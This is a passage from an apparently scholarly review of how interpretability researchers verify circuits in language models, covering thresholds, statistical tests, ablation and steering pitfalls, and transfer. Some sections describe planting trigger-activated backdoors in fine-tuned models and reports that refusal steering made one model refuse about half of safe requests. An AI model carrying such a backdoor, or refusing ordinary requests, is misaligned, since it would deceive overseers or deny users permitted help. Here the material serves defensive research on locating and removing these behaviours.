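A clear causal gap shows that the tested features affect the output more than random features do. To call the circuit verified, a researcher also needs a rule for how much of the behaviour the circuit must account for. Published rules differ enough that the same circuit can pass one and fail another.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, looked for the attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) through which Pythia-410M responds to the counts of two symbols in a prompt. A set of up to 12 heads had to meet two thresholds. Ablating the heads had to remove at least 85% of the difference in output between high and low counts, and replacing their outputs with averages from the opposite condition had to reproduce that difference with a score of at least 0.70. For one ordering of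 the symbols, the chosen 12 heads failed because ablating them removed only 65.5% of the difference, although ablating random sets from the same layers removed about 4%.

### Beating random circuits

The most lenient rule requires only that the circuit beat random circuits of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all 100, so the test couldn't separate good circuits from mediocre ones. Random edges are easy to beat because a small set of them may not form an unbroken path from the input to the output.

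A z-score gives more detail. It is the circuit's score minus the average score of random circuits, divided by the standard deviation of the random scores. A circuit can have a high z-score even if it has lost most of the behaviour. For example, if a circuit retains 30% of a behaviour, and random circuits retain 2% on average with a standard deviation of 2%, the z-score is 14. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the z-score as one of six kinds of check and do not combine them into a single verdict.

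### Retaining a share of performance

Many researchers call a circuit sufficient if, run alone, it retains a set share of the full model's performance. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, require accuracy above 0.9 times the full model's. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias, looks for the smallest circuit that recovers at least 80% of performance. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) instead sets a maximum drop in accuracy, ε, and notes that two different circuits can both stay within it.

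A simple ratio gives credit for guessing. Suppose the full model gets 95% of two-choice questions right and the circuit gets 86%. The ratio is 0.905, which passes a threshold of 0.9. Seth and colleagues use a normalised score that subtracts a baseline:

F = (y_circuit − y_corrupt) / (y_clean − y_corrupt).

Here y_clean is the full model's score on normal prompts, and y_corrupt is its score on prompts altered to change or remove the information that determines the answer. If y_corrupt is 50%, F is 0.36/0.45, or 0.80, and the circuit fails.

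Normalised scores become noisy when the denominator is close to zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates the noise floor, which is how far apart two measurements of the same circuit's score can be because of resampling alone. In one task variant, where an empty circuit scored almost as well as the full model, the noise floor was about 122 percentage points, too large for any threshold to be meaningful.

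The choice of threshold can also reverse a comparison. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one on sentences like the "Mary and John" example. The table gives the first tested number of edges that reached each level of faithfulness, which is the performance the circuit retains on its own.

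| Faithfulness required | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a 70% threshold, the ordinary model appears to have the smaller circuit, but at 95% it needs eight times as many edges as the other model. Some benchmarks avoid choosing a threshold by averaging faithfulness over all circuit sizes. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) objects that the usual average gives the step from 1% to 2% of the components the same weight as the step from 50% to 51%, by which point almost any ranking has already recovered the behaviour.

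Even when two circuits are the same size, the one with the higher score may not be the better one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made pairs of equally large circuits by swapping components in and out of known ones. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's on 100 prompts, then measured how often it gave the model's answer on 100 others. When activations from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit, the higher-scoring circuit gave the model's answer less often than the other in 4.4 to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. Among circuits from four automatic discovery methods, this happened in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs.

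Some disagreement is unsurprising, because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals, but the losses were sometimes large. On a task that involved predicting a later year, scoring circuits with zeros in place of the missing activations picked the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 percentage points in agreement. Geng and colleagues always measured agreement using activations from other prompts as replacements, so this result partly reflects a mismatch between two ways of removing the rest of the model. A circuit that passes a threshold under one replacement method should therefore be tested under another.

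### Formal hypothesis tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for three criteria of a good circuit: it should perform as well as the model, removing it should eliminate the behaviour, and it should contain no unnecessary edges. An earlier study of the indirect-object circuit had used similar criteria but had no reference distribution for judging whether a score was remarkable.

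The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the model's on every prompt. If the two are equally good, each should score higher about half the time, so the null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test ignores the size of each difference, so a circuit that always scores slightly lower than the model will fail, while one whose scores are far from the model's can pass if they are too high about as often as too low.

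The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores still vary with the intact model's scores across prompts. If they do, the rest of the model retains some information relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues measure the relationship with a statistic that can detect nonlinear patterns and obtain a p-value by shuffling the scores.

The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit, on the assumption that the path is useless, and measures how much removing one of the path's edges changes the score. Repeating this gives a distribution of score changes for useless edges. The test then removes each of the circuit's original edges in turn. The circuit fails if, for at least one of these edges, the test rejects the hypothesis that the edge matters more than 90% of the useless ones, after a Bonferroni correction.

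The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from short programs, so their mechanisms were known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
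| Predicting a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Conflicting |

The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by construction because they perform identically to their models. The circuits from trained models beat the full model on only 3 to 24% of prompts. Removing about half the edges of the later-year circuit, or about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, would have little effect on faithfulness. The main text counts the documentation circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from useless edges.

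A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, so passing is easier with fewer prompts. A circuit that outperforms the model on 2 of 10 prompts passes the equivalence test, with a p-value of 0.18, but one that does so on 20 of 100 clearly fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real difference.

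They also proposed two more flexible tests that compare the candidate with 100 random circuits built from complete paths. The candidate has to beat 96 of the 100 to show, at the 5% level, that it beats at least 90% of such circuits. Researchers can make the test harder by enlarging the random circuits. When run alone, the indirect-object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model. The other two were significantly more faithful only when the random circuits were about 30% the size of the model.

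In the removal version of the test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. But for the indirect-object and later-year tasks, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the replacement activations came from similar prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

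*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls these tests the closest existing version of the testing it recommends. Other researchers have replaced sampling with proof. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a solver checked a three-edge circuit for quotation marks on all 1,280 prompts in a declared set, which leaves no sampling error within that set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that circuits in vision models agree with the full model across continuous regions of inputs.

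### Removing a behaviour completely

Masiak and colleagues used a much stricter rule in their TopKLoRA study. They fine-tuned three language models so that a tag in the prompt triggered a fixed response in place of a normal answer, a hidden behaviour called a backdoor. They froze the original weights and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to one or more layers. A TopKLoRA adapter computes many units for each token but keeps only the most active, such as 8 of 64. Each unit adds a learned direction to the output, like a transcoder feature, but the units learn from the task itself rather than from reconstructing activations.

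The researchers divided the prompts by purpose:

| Prompts | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 64 | Estimate each unit's contribution |
| 80 | Eliminate units the behaviour doesn't need |
| 1,000 | Choose the circuit's size and verify it |
| 4,000 | Check removal on fresh prompts |

They first scored the units by comparing each triggered prompt with the same prompt under a harmless tag. Then they went through the units from weakest to strongest, discarding each one if the remaining units still passed both verification tests on the 80 prompts. In the final ranking, they placed the surviving units above the discarded ones. Finally, they tried a list of set sizes fixed in advance, from smallest to largest, and kept the first set that passed both tests on the 1,000 prompts.

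The circuit passed the necessity test if setting its units to zero eliminated the backdoor response on all 1,000 triggered prompts. For the sufficiency test, everything in the adapter except the circuit's units was set to zero, and the result was compared with the intact model prompt by prompt. The circuit passed this test if the backdoor's success rate fell by no more than two standard errors.

Every model in the main comparison yielded a verified circuit. On the 4,000 fresh prompts, ablating the circuit removed the backdoor completely in 65 of 75 models and left at most three responses containing the trained phrase (under 0.1%) in each of the other ten. Some of these 14 remaining responses may have been ordinary answers that happened to contain the phrase, but the researchers did not keep the generated text, so this cannot be checked.

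A circuit could pass both tests and still be large. In ordinary adapters, which keep every unit active, the median verified circuit contained 41 to 97% of the units, depending on the model and the layers adapted. Ablating a random set of the same size usually removed the backdoor too. The TopKLoRA circuits were smaller in all 30 matched comparisons, and ablating random sets of their size usually left the backdoor intact.

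A circuit could also pass even if its ablation was imprecise. When the TopKLoRA adapter covered only one layer of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the verified circuit typically removed 88% of the improvement in instruction-following from fine-tuning. Adapters spread over several layers kept nearly all of that improvement after ablation. An exact-zero rule should therefore come with a random control and a test of unrelated abilities.

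### What zero failures can establish

A backdoor that never appears in 1,000 prompts may still appear in the next 1,000. If the true failure rate is π, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α and solving for π gives the upper confidence limit that Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, recommend for small medical trials:

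π_upper = 1 − α^(1/n).

With α = 0.05, this is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Prompts with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% |

A circuit test with 60 held-out prompts can't rule out a failure rate of almost one in twenty, even if every ablation works. The models with three backdoor responses in 4,000 prompts had an observed rate of 0.075%, with a corresponding upper limit of about 0.19%.

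The bound applies only to prompts like those tested, and only if the researcher fixed the circuit before seeing the results. That was true of the 4,000 fresh prompts but not of the 1,000 used to choose the circuit's size. For example, suppose five candidate sizes each have a true failure rate of 0.2%. Each has a 13.5% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 prompts. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one size showed no failures would be 52%. Nested circuits share units and are tested on the same prompts, so choosing among them raises the chance by less than this.

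In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) used a further split of the prompts to check circuits selected under a different rule. The method retrains a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, then uses 2,000 validation prompts to select the smallest circuit whose accuracy is within 0.05 of the full model's. All 96 selected circuits met this limit on the validation prompts by construction. On 1,000 test prompts examined only once, 91 still met it, and the other five missed by a median of 0.009. The bias from selection was small in that study, which used thousands of prompts, but it could be much larger with only 60 prompts.

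### What two standard errors allow

Adding prompts makes the necessity test harder to pass, and it can do the same for a sufficiency test based on standard errors. Suppose the intact model gives the backdoor response on 95% of prompts. If a researcher treated the intact model and the isolated circuit as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 percentage point with 1,000 prompts and 3.4 with 80. If the test allowed a drop of two standard errors, the circuit could lose about 2 points with 1,000 prompts, or 7 with 80, and still pass.

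Masiak and colleagues' paired comparison is much stricter when the circuit only loses responses and never gains any. If it loses x responses out of n, the loss is x/n and its standard error is approximately √x/n. The rule therefore requires x ≤ 2√x, which allows at most four losses. With the exact formula, the circuit passes with three losses but fails with four, whatever the number of prompts. The largest loss that passes is therefore 0.3% on 1,000 prompts but 3.75% on 80.

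Gains make the paired rule more lenient. If a circuit loses the response on 40 of 1,000 prompts and gains it on 28 others, the net loss is 1.2 percentage points and the standard error is about 0.8. The circuit passes, even though its behaviour differs from the model's on 68 prompts. A researcher can avoid both problems by setting the largest acceptable loss in advance and requiring the whole confidence interval for the net loss to fall below it. Reporting gains and losses separately would also show whether the circuit responds to the same prompts as the full model.

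Masiak and colleagues used the 4,000 fresh prompts to check necessity by removing the selected circuit, so the evidence that it is necessary is stronger than the evidence that it is sufficient.

### Planting a circuit to test the test

Researchers rarely know the true circuit in a language model, so they can't easily tell whether a verification rule accepts the right ones. Masiak and colleagues addressed this by controlling where a backdoor could form. They adapted 63 modules in nine layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 64 units per module. During training, examples with the trigger could change only the first d units in each module, while ordinary examples could change all of them. Ablating those first d units removed the backdoor on all 4,000 fresh prompts, which confirmed that the behaviour depended on them.

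The researchers then ran their usual discovery and verification procedure without restricting it to the planted units. It produced a verified circuit in 11 of the 12 models.

| Planted units per module | Median share of the verified circuit inside the planted set | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 42% | 1.6% |

In control models trained without the restriction, only 11% of the verified circuit fell among the same eight units per module, which is about chance level. The procedure therefore located the planted region well above chance at every width. But with one or two planted units per module, more than half of a typical verified circuit lay outside the region, so a circuit could pass the rule and still include units that weren't part of the mechanism. The comparison also can't show how much of the true circuit the procedure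 recovered, because planting limits where the mechanism can form but doesn't determine which of those units it uses.

The sufficiency test also rejected sets that contained a working circuit. Keeping the entire planted set passed in only 2 of the 11 models, although smaller subsets passed in all 11. As the researchers added planted units in ranked order, the backdoor's success rate rose to nearly 100% within the first 10 to 30 units and then fell. Some planted units apparently suppress the response when the rest of the adapter is off. A failure at one size therefore doesn't rule out the circuit at other sizes.

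Different searches can also produce different verified circuits. When Masiak and colleagues repeated the elimination step in random order on unplanted, single-layer Gemma models, every resulting circuit passed verification. Pairs of these circuits overlapped by only 7 to 23%, measured as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. Three to nine units were kept in every search, and these are better candidates for the core of the mechanism than the other units in any one verified circuit.

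## When ablation or amplification misleads

A circuit can pass or fail a careful test because of the intervention itself. Amplification can push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, and ablation can miss a feature when another part of the model makes up for its loss. A control that edits random features catches these errors only if they also occur with those edits.

### Activations outside the normal range

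Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some published experiments multiply features by as much as 15. They found that even common, milder edits move activations away from those the model produces by itself. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre.

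An edit that pushes activations outside their normal range can mislead if it activates a later unit that is inactive on ordinary text. Suppose the unit computes ReLU(x − 8), where x is a feature's activation and never exceeds 6 on ordinary text. The unit normally outputs 0, but multiplying an activation of 2 by five gives 10, which raises the output to 2. If the unit promotes the correct answer, amplification can make the model answer correctly through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. Leaving the normal range is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers. For example, if a weight matrix W multiplies the activation h, and the edit v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the output of W stays the same.

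In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways of this kind in four language models. The planted units were inactive on every unedited prompt, so the models behaved as before. They switched the units off to tell which successful edits had relied on them.

The obvious check is to measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score responses, flags an activation if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. This distance accounts for how much activations naturally vary in each direction. The threshold should depend on the number of dimensions, because normally distributed activations in 100 dimensions typically lie about 10 from their mean.

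Liu and Chen found such distances unreliable. They scored each distance by its AUC, the chance that it ranks an edit that succeeded through a planted pathway above one that succeeded normally. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The average AUC for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than guessing in every model. A likely reason is that the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking edits change the answer.

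One check repeats the edited run while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range seen on natural prompts with the same answer. If the answer's lead shrinks sharply, the edit relied on abnormal activity. The check's AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways drove individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal.

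In the unmodified models, the check found heavy reliance on out-of-range neurons in at most 0.8% of successful standard edits. This low rate is reassuring for amplification because some of these edits pushed activations by up to five times the average difference between two classes of prompt. But the check caught at most 2.6% of successes that worked through planted in-range pathways, so it could have missed natural pathways of that type.

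Edits that researchers optimise for success are riskier. When Liu and Chen trained an edit to change the pronoun in models with the more visible planted pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes went through those pathways. Trying many multipliers and keeping the one that repairs the most prompts is a mild form of the same optimisation.

### Nonlinear responses and ceilings

The gradient predictions that Guo and colleagues tested became much less accurate as the edits grew. The table shows how often the measured effect per unit differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted value, with ranges across the four models.

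| Features chosen by | Missed by over half at the feature's maximum activation | Missed by over half at five times the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| FDFI | 4–24% | 65–74% |
| Probe coefficient | 7–15% | 39–60% |

For the FDFI features, the model's most likely first answer token changed in 5 to 22% of cases at the shorter distance and in 30 to 68% at the longer one. Each measured effect combined pushes in both directions, which cancels some of the curvature. The error could therefore be larger for a push in only one direction, such as amplification.

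Normalisation is one source of curvature. Suppose the residual stream at some token has length 100, and an amplified feature adds a vector of length L at right angles to it. If normalisation rescales the sum to length 1, the feature's part has length L/√(100² + L²), and the original vector's part shrinks to 100/√(100² + L²).

| Length added | Feature's part after normalisation | Original vector after normalisation |
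|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Raising the length of the added vector from 100 to 400 increases the feature's component by only 37% but shrinks everything else by two-thirds. An effect that levels off while predictions for unrelated tokens get worse is the warning sign. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same place shows how much of the deterioration comes from the size of the edit.

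An effective feature can also look weak when the output is already close to its maximum. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) amplified a proposed safety circuit in a small Llama-3.2 model. The model refused 96.2% of 520 harmful requests at normal strength and 99.4% at tenfold amplification. When they scaled random features instead, the refusal rate varied within ±8% of its mean, so a rise of 3.2 percentage points doesn't stand out.

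The same result looks stronger as a reduction in failures. The percentages correspond to 500 and 517 refusals out of 520 prompts, so amplification eliminated a net 17 of the 20 failures. Comparing the circuit with random features on the 20 prompts that initially failed would be more informative than on all 520, although 20 is a small sample.

### Reading a curve over multipliers

Testing several multipliers helps distinguish a real effect from one caused by too large a multiplier. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for three invented circuits, starting at 0.40 for each.

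| Multiplier | Graded | Collapsing | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

In the graded column, every increase of 1 in the multiplier adds 1 to the answer's logit. The results at 0.5 and 1.5 are the best evidence of how the model normally works, because those edits change it least.

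The collapsing circuit behaves almost identically up to a multiplier of 2, but the model breaks down at higher multipliers. A researcher who tried only multipliers of 0 and 5 would find that both lower the probability and might conclude that the features have no consistent role. A similar breakdown could explain why fivefold amplification hurt three of the four Qwen-3 models that Mao and colleagues tested.

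The jumping circuit would look like a successful repair if the researcher tried only fivefold amplification. But ablation and moderate changes have no effect, so there is little sign that the model relies on these features at their normal strength. A natural threshold could produce the same jump. The researcher can test this by checking whether the features ever reach such high activations on ordinary text and whether the answer is then more likely.

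*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a collapsing curve for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Steering the models more strongly towards refusal made them refuse more unsafe requests, up to a coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.5. At larger coefficients, refusals fell to nearly zero. The refusal rate peaked at 90 to 95% for the 4B model and 40 to 77% for the 1.7B model.

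The score can fall while the model still writes coherent text. The protocol in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* checks whether the text is coherent at every coefficient. It classes a reversal as a mode switch if the text is still coherent and as a breakdown if it isn't. It also compares the damage with the damage caused by random directions of the same size.

Features also differ in how large a coefficient they need to change behaviour. Khan and colleagues defined a feature's steerability as the smallest coefficient that produces a set improvement in behaviour. Features whose directions had many close neighbours in the dictionary needed smaller coefficients than isolated ones. The same multiplier can therefore be too small for some features in a circuit and too large for others.

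### Backup pathways

Ablation can understate a feature's importance when later parts of the model compensate. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name in sentences like the "Mary and John" example, and researchers have documented eight other heads as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablation could find these backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model distinguished the backups from the other heads with an AUC of only 0.60. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.94.

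A circuit researcher can do the same with features by ablating the top ten on discovery prompts, recomputing the attributions in the edited model, and noting which features have gained importance. If ablating the top ten and these newly important features together does much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, backup was hiding part of the mechanism.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) suggest that some later components always push against the answer, in proportion to an earlier signal, and that ablating the signal removes this opposition. This would explain the effect called "backup" without spare parts that switch on after damage. Suppose some neurons add 4 to the correct answer's lead over the wrong one, and a later component responds by subtracting 1. Removing the neurons lowers the lead by 3, which is their true total effect but understates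 their direct contribution.

To test for backups, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They found the one or two neurons in each model that mattered most for the verdict, then weakened and reversed those neurons' signal in steps. Of the 81 later directions they measured, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of these pushed against the signal. A backup would have stayed flat until the signal was weak and then risen. Rescaling by normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. The experiment covered a single task, so it doesn't rule out backups elsewhere.

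Compensation can also grow with the size of the ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten of Pythia-410M's retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the prompt, one after another. Backup heads responded more strongly as more retrieval heads were removed. Heads that suppress copied tokens did so less and less, and by the tenth removal they had almost stopped.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

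Zero is usually a natural value for a sparse feature, but not for one that is active on every prompt in the task. Ahmad and colleagues give a formula for comparing replacement values. Take two matched prompts with opposite answers. Let m be the midpoint of the two activations, and let Δ be the other prompt's activation minus this prompt's. Replacing the activation with v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

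Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. On the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the activation at 5, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and a dose of −1 replaces the activation with 3, the value from the opposite answer.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | +4 |
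| Mean of both kinds (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from a true statement (5) | +1 | −1 |
| Value from a false statement (3) | −1 | +1 |

Setting this feature to zero pushes the true statement far beyond the normal value for a false one and strengthens the "false" signal on the false statement fourfold, so it does more than delete the feature's signal. The sign of this problem is that ablation favours the same answer on both true and false statements.

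Replacing the activation with the mean avoids this bias on average, but a pair with a small Δ can still receive a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1. Resampling, which copies the value from a randomly chosen prompt, may change nothing or swap the signal completely. The variance of the resampled dose was between 1.35 and 2.48 in Ahmad and colleagues' data, so researchers need to average over many draws.

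Mean ablation and zero ablation can also give different results because mean ablation tests whether the model depends on differences in the feature's activation between prompts, while zero ablation tests whether it depends on the feature being active at all. If a feature has an activation of 3 on every prompt, mean ablation changes nothing, but zero ablation may destroy the behaviour. The choice of replacement value affected the results of Shi and colleagues' removal test. A researcher should try at least two replacement values and, if the results differ, compare each value with the feature's normal range.

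### Features that write the answer

A strongly active feature that promotes the answer token shortly before the output usually ranks high, because its effect reaches the logits with little interference. Ablating the feature can remove the answer without revealing how the model chose it.

In Llama-3-8B, Ahmad and colleagues found a neuron that promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". Replacing its activation with the value from the opposite statement cut the verdict's total margin by 52.7%, from 7.78 to 3.67. This is strong evidence that the model expresses its verdict through the neuron, but it doesn't explain how the model recalled the fact. A component that promotes the right words also isn't necessarily important. Other directions in the same models promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, but some had no effect or opposed the correct verdict.

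A researcher can identify answer-writing features by testing the circuit's features on another task with the same answer. If ablating a "say Paris" feature lowers the log-probability of "Paris" by 2 both in questions about capitals and in sentences about the Eiffel Tower, the feature isn't specific to recalling capitals. Another check is to freeze all other features during the ablation, since an answer-writing feature will still have nearly all of its effect. The researcher can then repeat the main test without the answer-writing features, or compare the circuit with other features that promote the same token.

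### Broad mechanisms that look narrow

Ablating a short list of features can have a much larger effect than ablating a random control set, even if the list accounts for little of the behaviour. Suppose 400 features each add 0.02 to the answer's logit. Ablating ten of them lowers the logit by 0.2, and ablating ten random active features lowers it by 0.01. The effect is 20 times that of the control but only 2.5% of the 400 features' combined contribution of 8.

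An effect that keeps growing as the researcher ablates more features is a sign of a broad mechanism. Detecting this growth requires testing sets of different sizes, such as 10, 50, 100 and 400 features, rather than only the top ten. The researcher should also report what share of the full effect the chosen set accounts for.

Describing a circuit's size as a percentage can also make a broad mechanism sound narrow. Liu and colleagues call their safety circuit tiny because it contains 1.2 to 1.8% of the transcoder features. Hanna and Ameisen used dictionaries with 163,840 features per layer for Qwen-3. In dictionaries of that size, 1.2% would be almost 2,000 features in every layer.

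### Large interventions as a means of control

Many of these objections matter less to someone who wants to control a model than to someone who wants to explain it. An engineer who amplifies a feature to make a model refuse dangerous requests needs it to refuse reliably, but may not care whether it normally refuses through the same mechanism. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from abnormal activations depends on the claim being made. Liu and Chen also accept that abnormal activity may be tolerable if the claim is only that an edit can control the behaviour.

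*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. Stronger steering raised the score for the intended type in all seven cases, and the best score was above 0.9 in four. But fluency and formatting deteriorated at high strengths, so the best setting for control was not the strongest one.

Side effects are therefore the main concern when steering is used to control a model. The steering that made Qwen3-4B refuse more unsafe requests also made it refuse up to about 52% of the safe requests in one dataset. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which features could be steered with few side effects. The predictions used properties such as how crowded a feature's direction is, which other features are active with it, and how widely it directly affects the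 logits.

Duan measured the consistency and spread of 300 features in each of four models. Consistency was the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature's effect on the logits in each context and its average effect. Spread was the number of later features that steering disturbed, divided by the size of the change in the logits. Duan then selected unseen features with the best and worst predictions and steered them in new contexts.

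| Model | Consistency, best vs worst predictions | Spread, best vs worst predictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 (not significant) | 0.21 vs 0.28 |

The predictions helped on at least one measure in every model, but only GPT-2 Small improved on both. Its improvement in spread was not statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests, and it weakened when Duan doubled the steering strength. The method may therefore be least useful for strong steering, where it is most needed.

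The property that best predicted how many later features a feature would disturb was not the same in all four models. In GPT-2 Small, the best predictor was crowding, which had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the number of later features disturbed. Khan and colleagues found that crowded features need a smaller push, so the features that are easiest to steer may also disturb the most other features.

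## How far a held-out result carries

A random split tests a circuit on new prompts of the same kind, such as the same sentence about different countries. To support a broader claim, researchers need test prompts that differ more from the ones used to find the circuit.

| What changes in the test | What a pass adds |
|---|---|
| Prompts only | The effect doesn't depend on the particular prompts used for discovery |
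| Template | The features matter for more than one wording or format |
| Topic or word frequency | The effect doesn't depend on familiar subjects or common words |
| Task | The features do a job that several behaviours share |
| Model | Other models have a similar mechanism |

### Wider tests

Some circuits carry over to new templates. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Pythia models that make a verb agree with its subject. They used only phrases like "The key to the cabinet", in which a second noun separates the subject from the verb. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, 18 MLP neurons and one attention head captured most of the agreement behaviour. This circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and examples from Wikipedia.

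Other circuits are narrower. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses 32 variants of four tasks, made by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. Each variant had 600 discovery prompts and 200 test prompts. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. A circuit counted as transferring if it did as well on the other variant as the circuit found on that variant, allowing for noise. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven.

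One task gave the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asked what a particular box contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, though most people would call this a single task. But in a task about completing repeated sequences, all nine pairs transferred both ways, so a change in the prompts doesn't always require a new circuit.

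How well a circuit transfers can also depend on which prompts it was found on. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gave Pythia models a sequence of unrelated words, repeated the beginning, and measured whether they copied the next word from it. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words got 92.1% of the common-word prompts right, while circuits found on common words got 71.7% of the rarer-word prompts right. The rare-word circuits were larger, which probably explains the difference. On subject-verb agreement, where they were not consistently larger, the pattern reversed in four of five models. A researcher who finds a circuit on easy prompts should therefore test it on harder ones.

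Testing on another task requires predicting the result. Ablating an answer-writing feature should affect the output wherever that answer is right, whereas ablating a circuit specific to one behaviour should leave other behaviours unchanged. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested this specificity in a model trained on short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some proofs needed one rule and others combined several. The researchers ablated the components that appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in the matching single-rule circuits. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

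A list of features can't be moved to another model, because each model has its own dictionary, so researchers have to repeat both the discovery and the test. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit paper by Seth and colleagues, did this for two tasks in each of six model families. All twelve circuits beat random ones of the same size, and all recovered at least 91% of the behaviour when the researchers patched in activations. But when they set everything outside the circuit to zero, the share of the behaviour retained ranged from 24% to 100%, so whether the finding replicated in every model depends on the measure.

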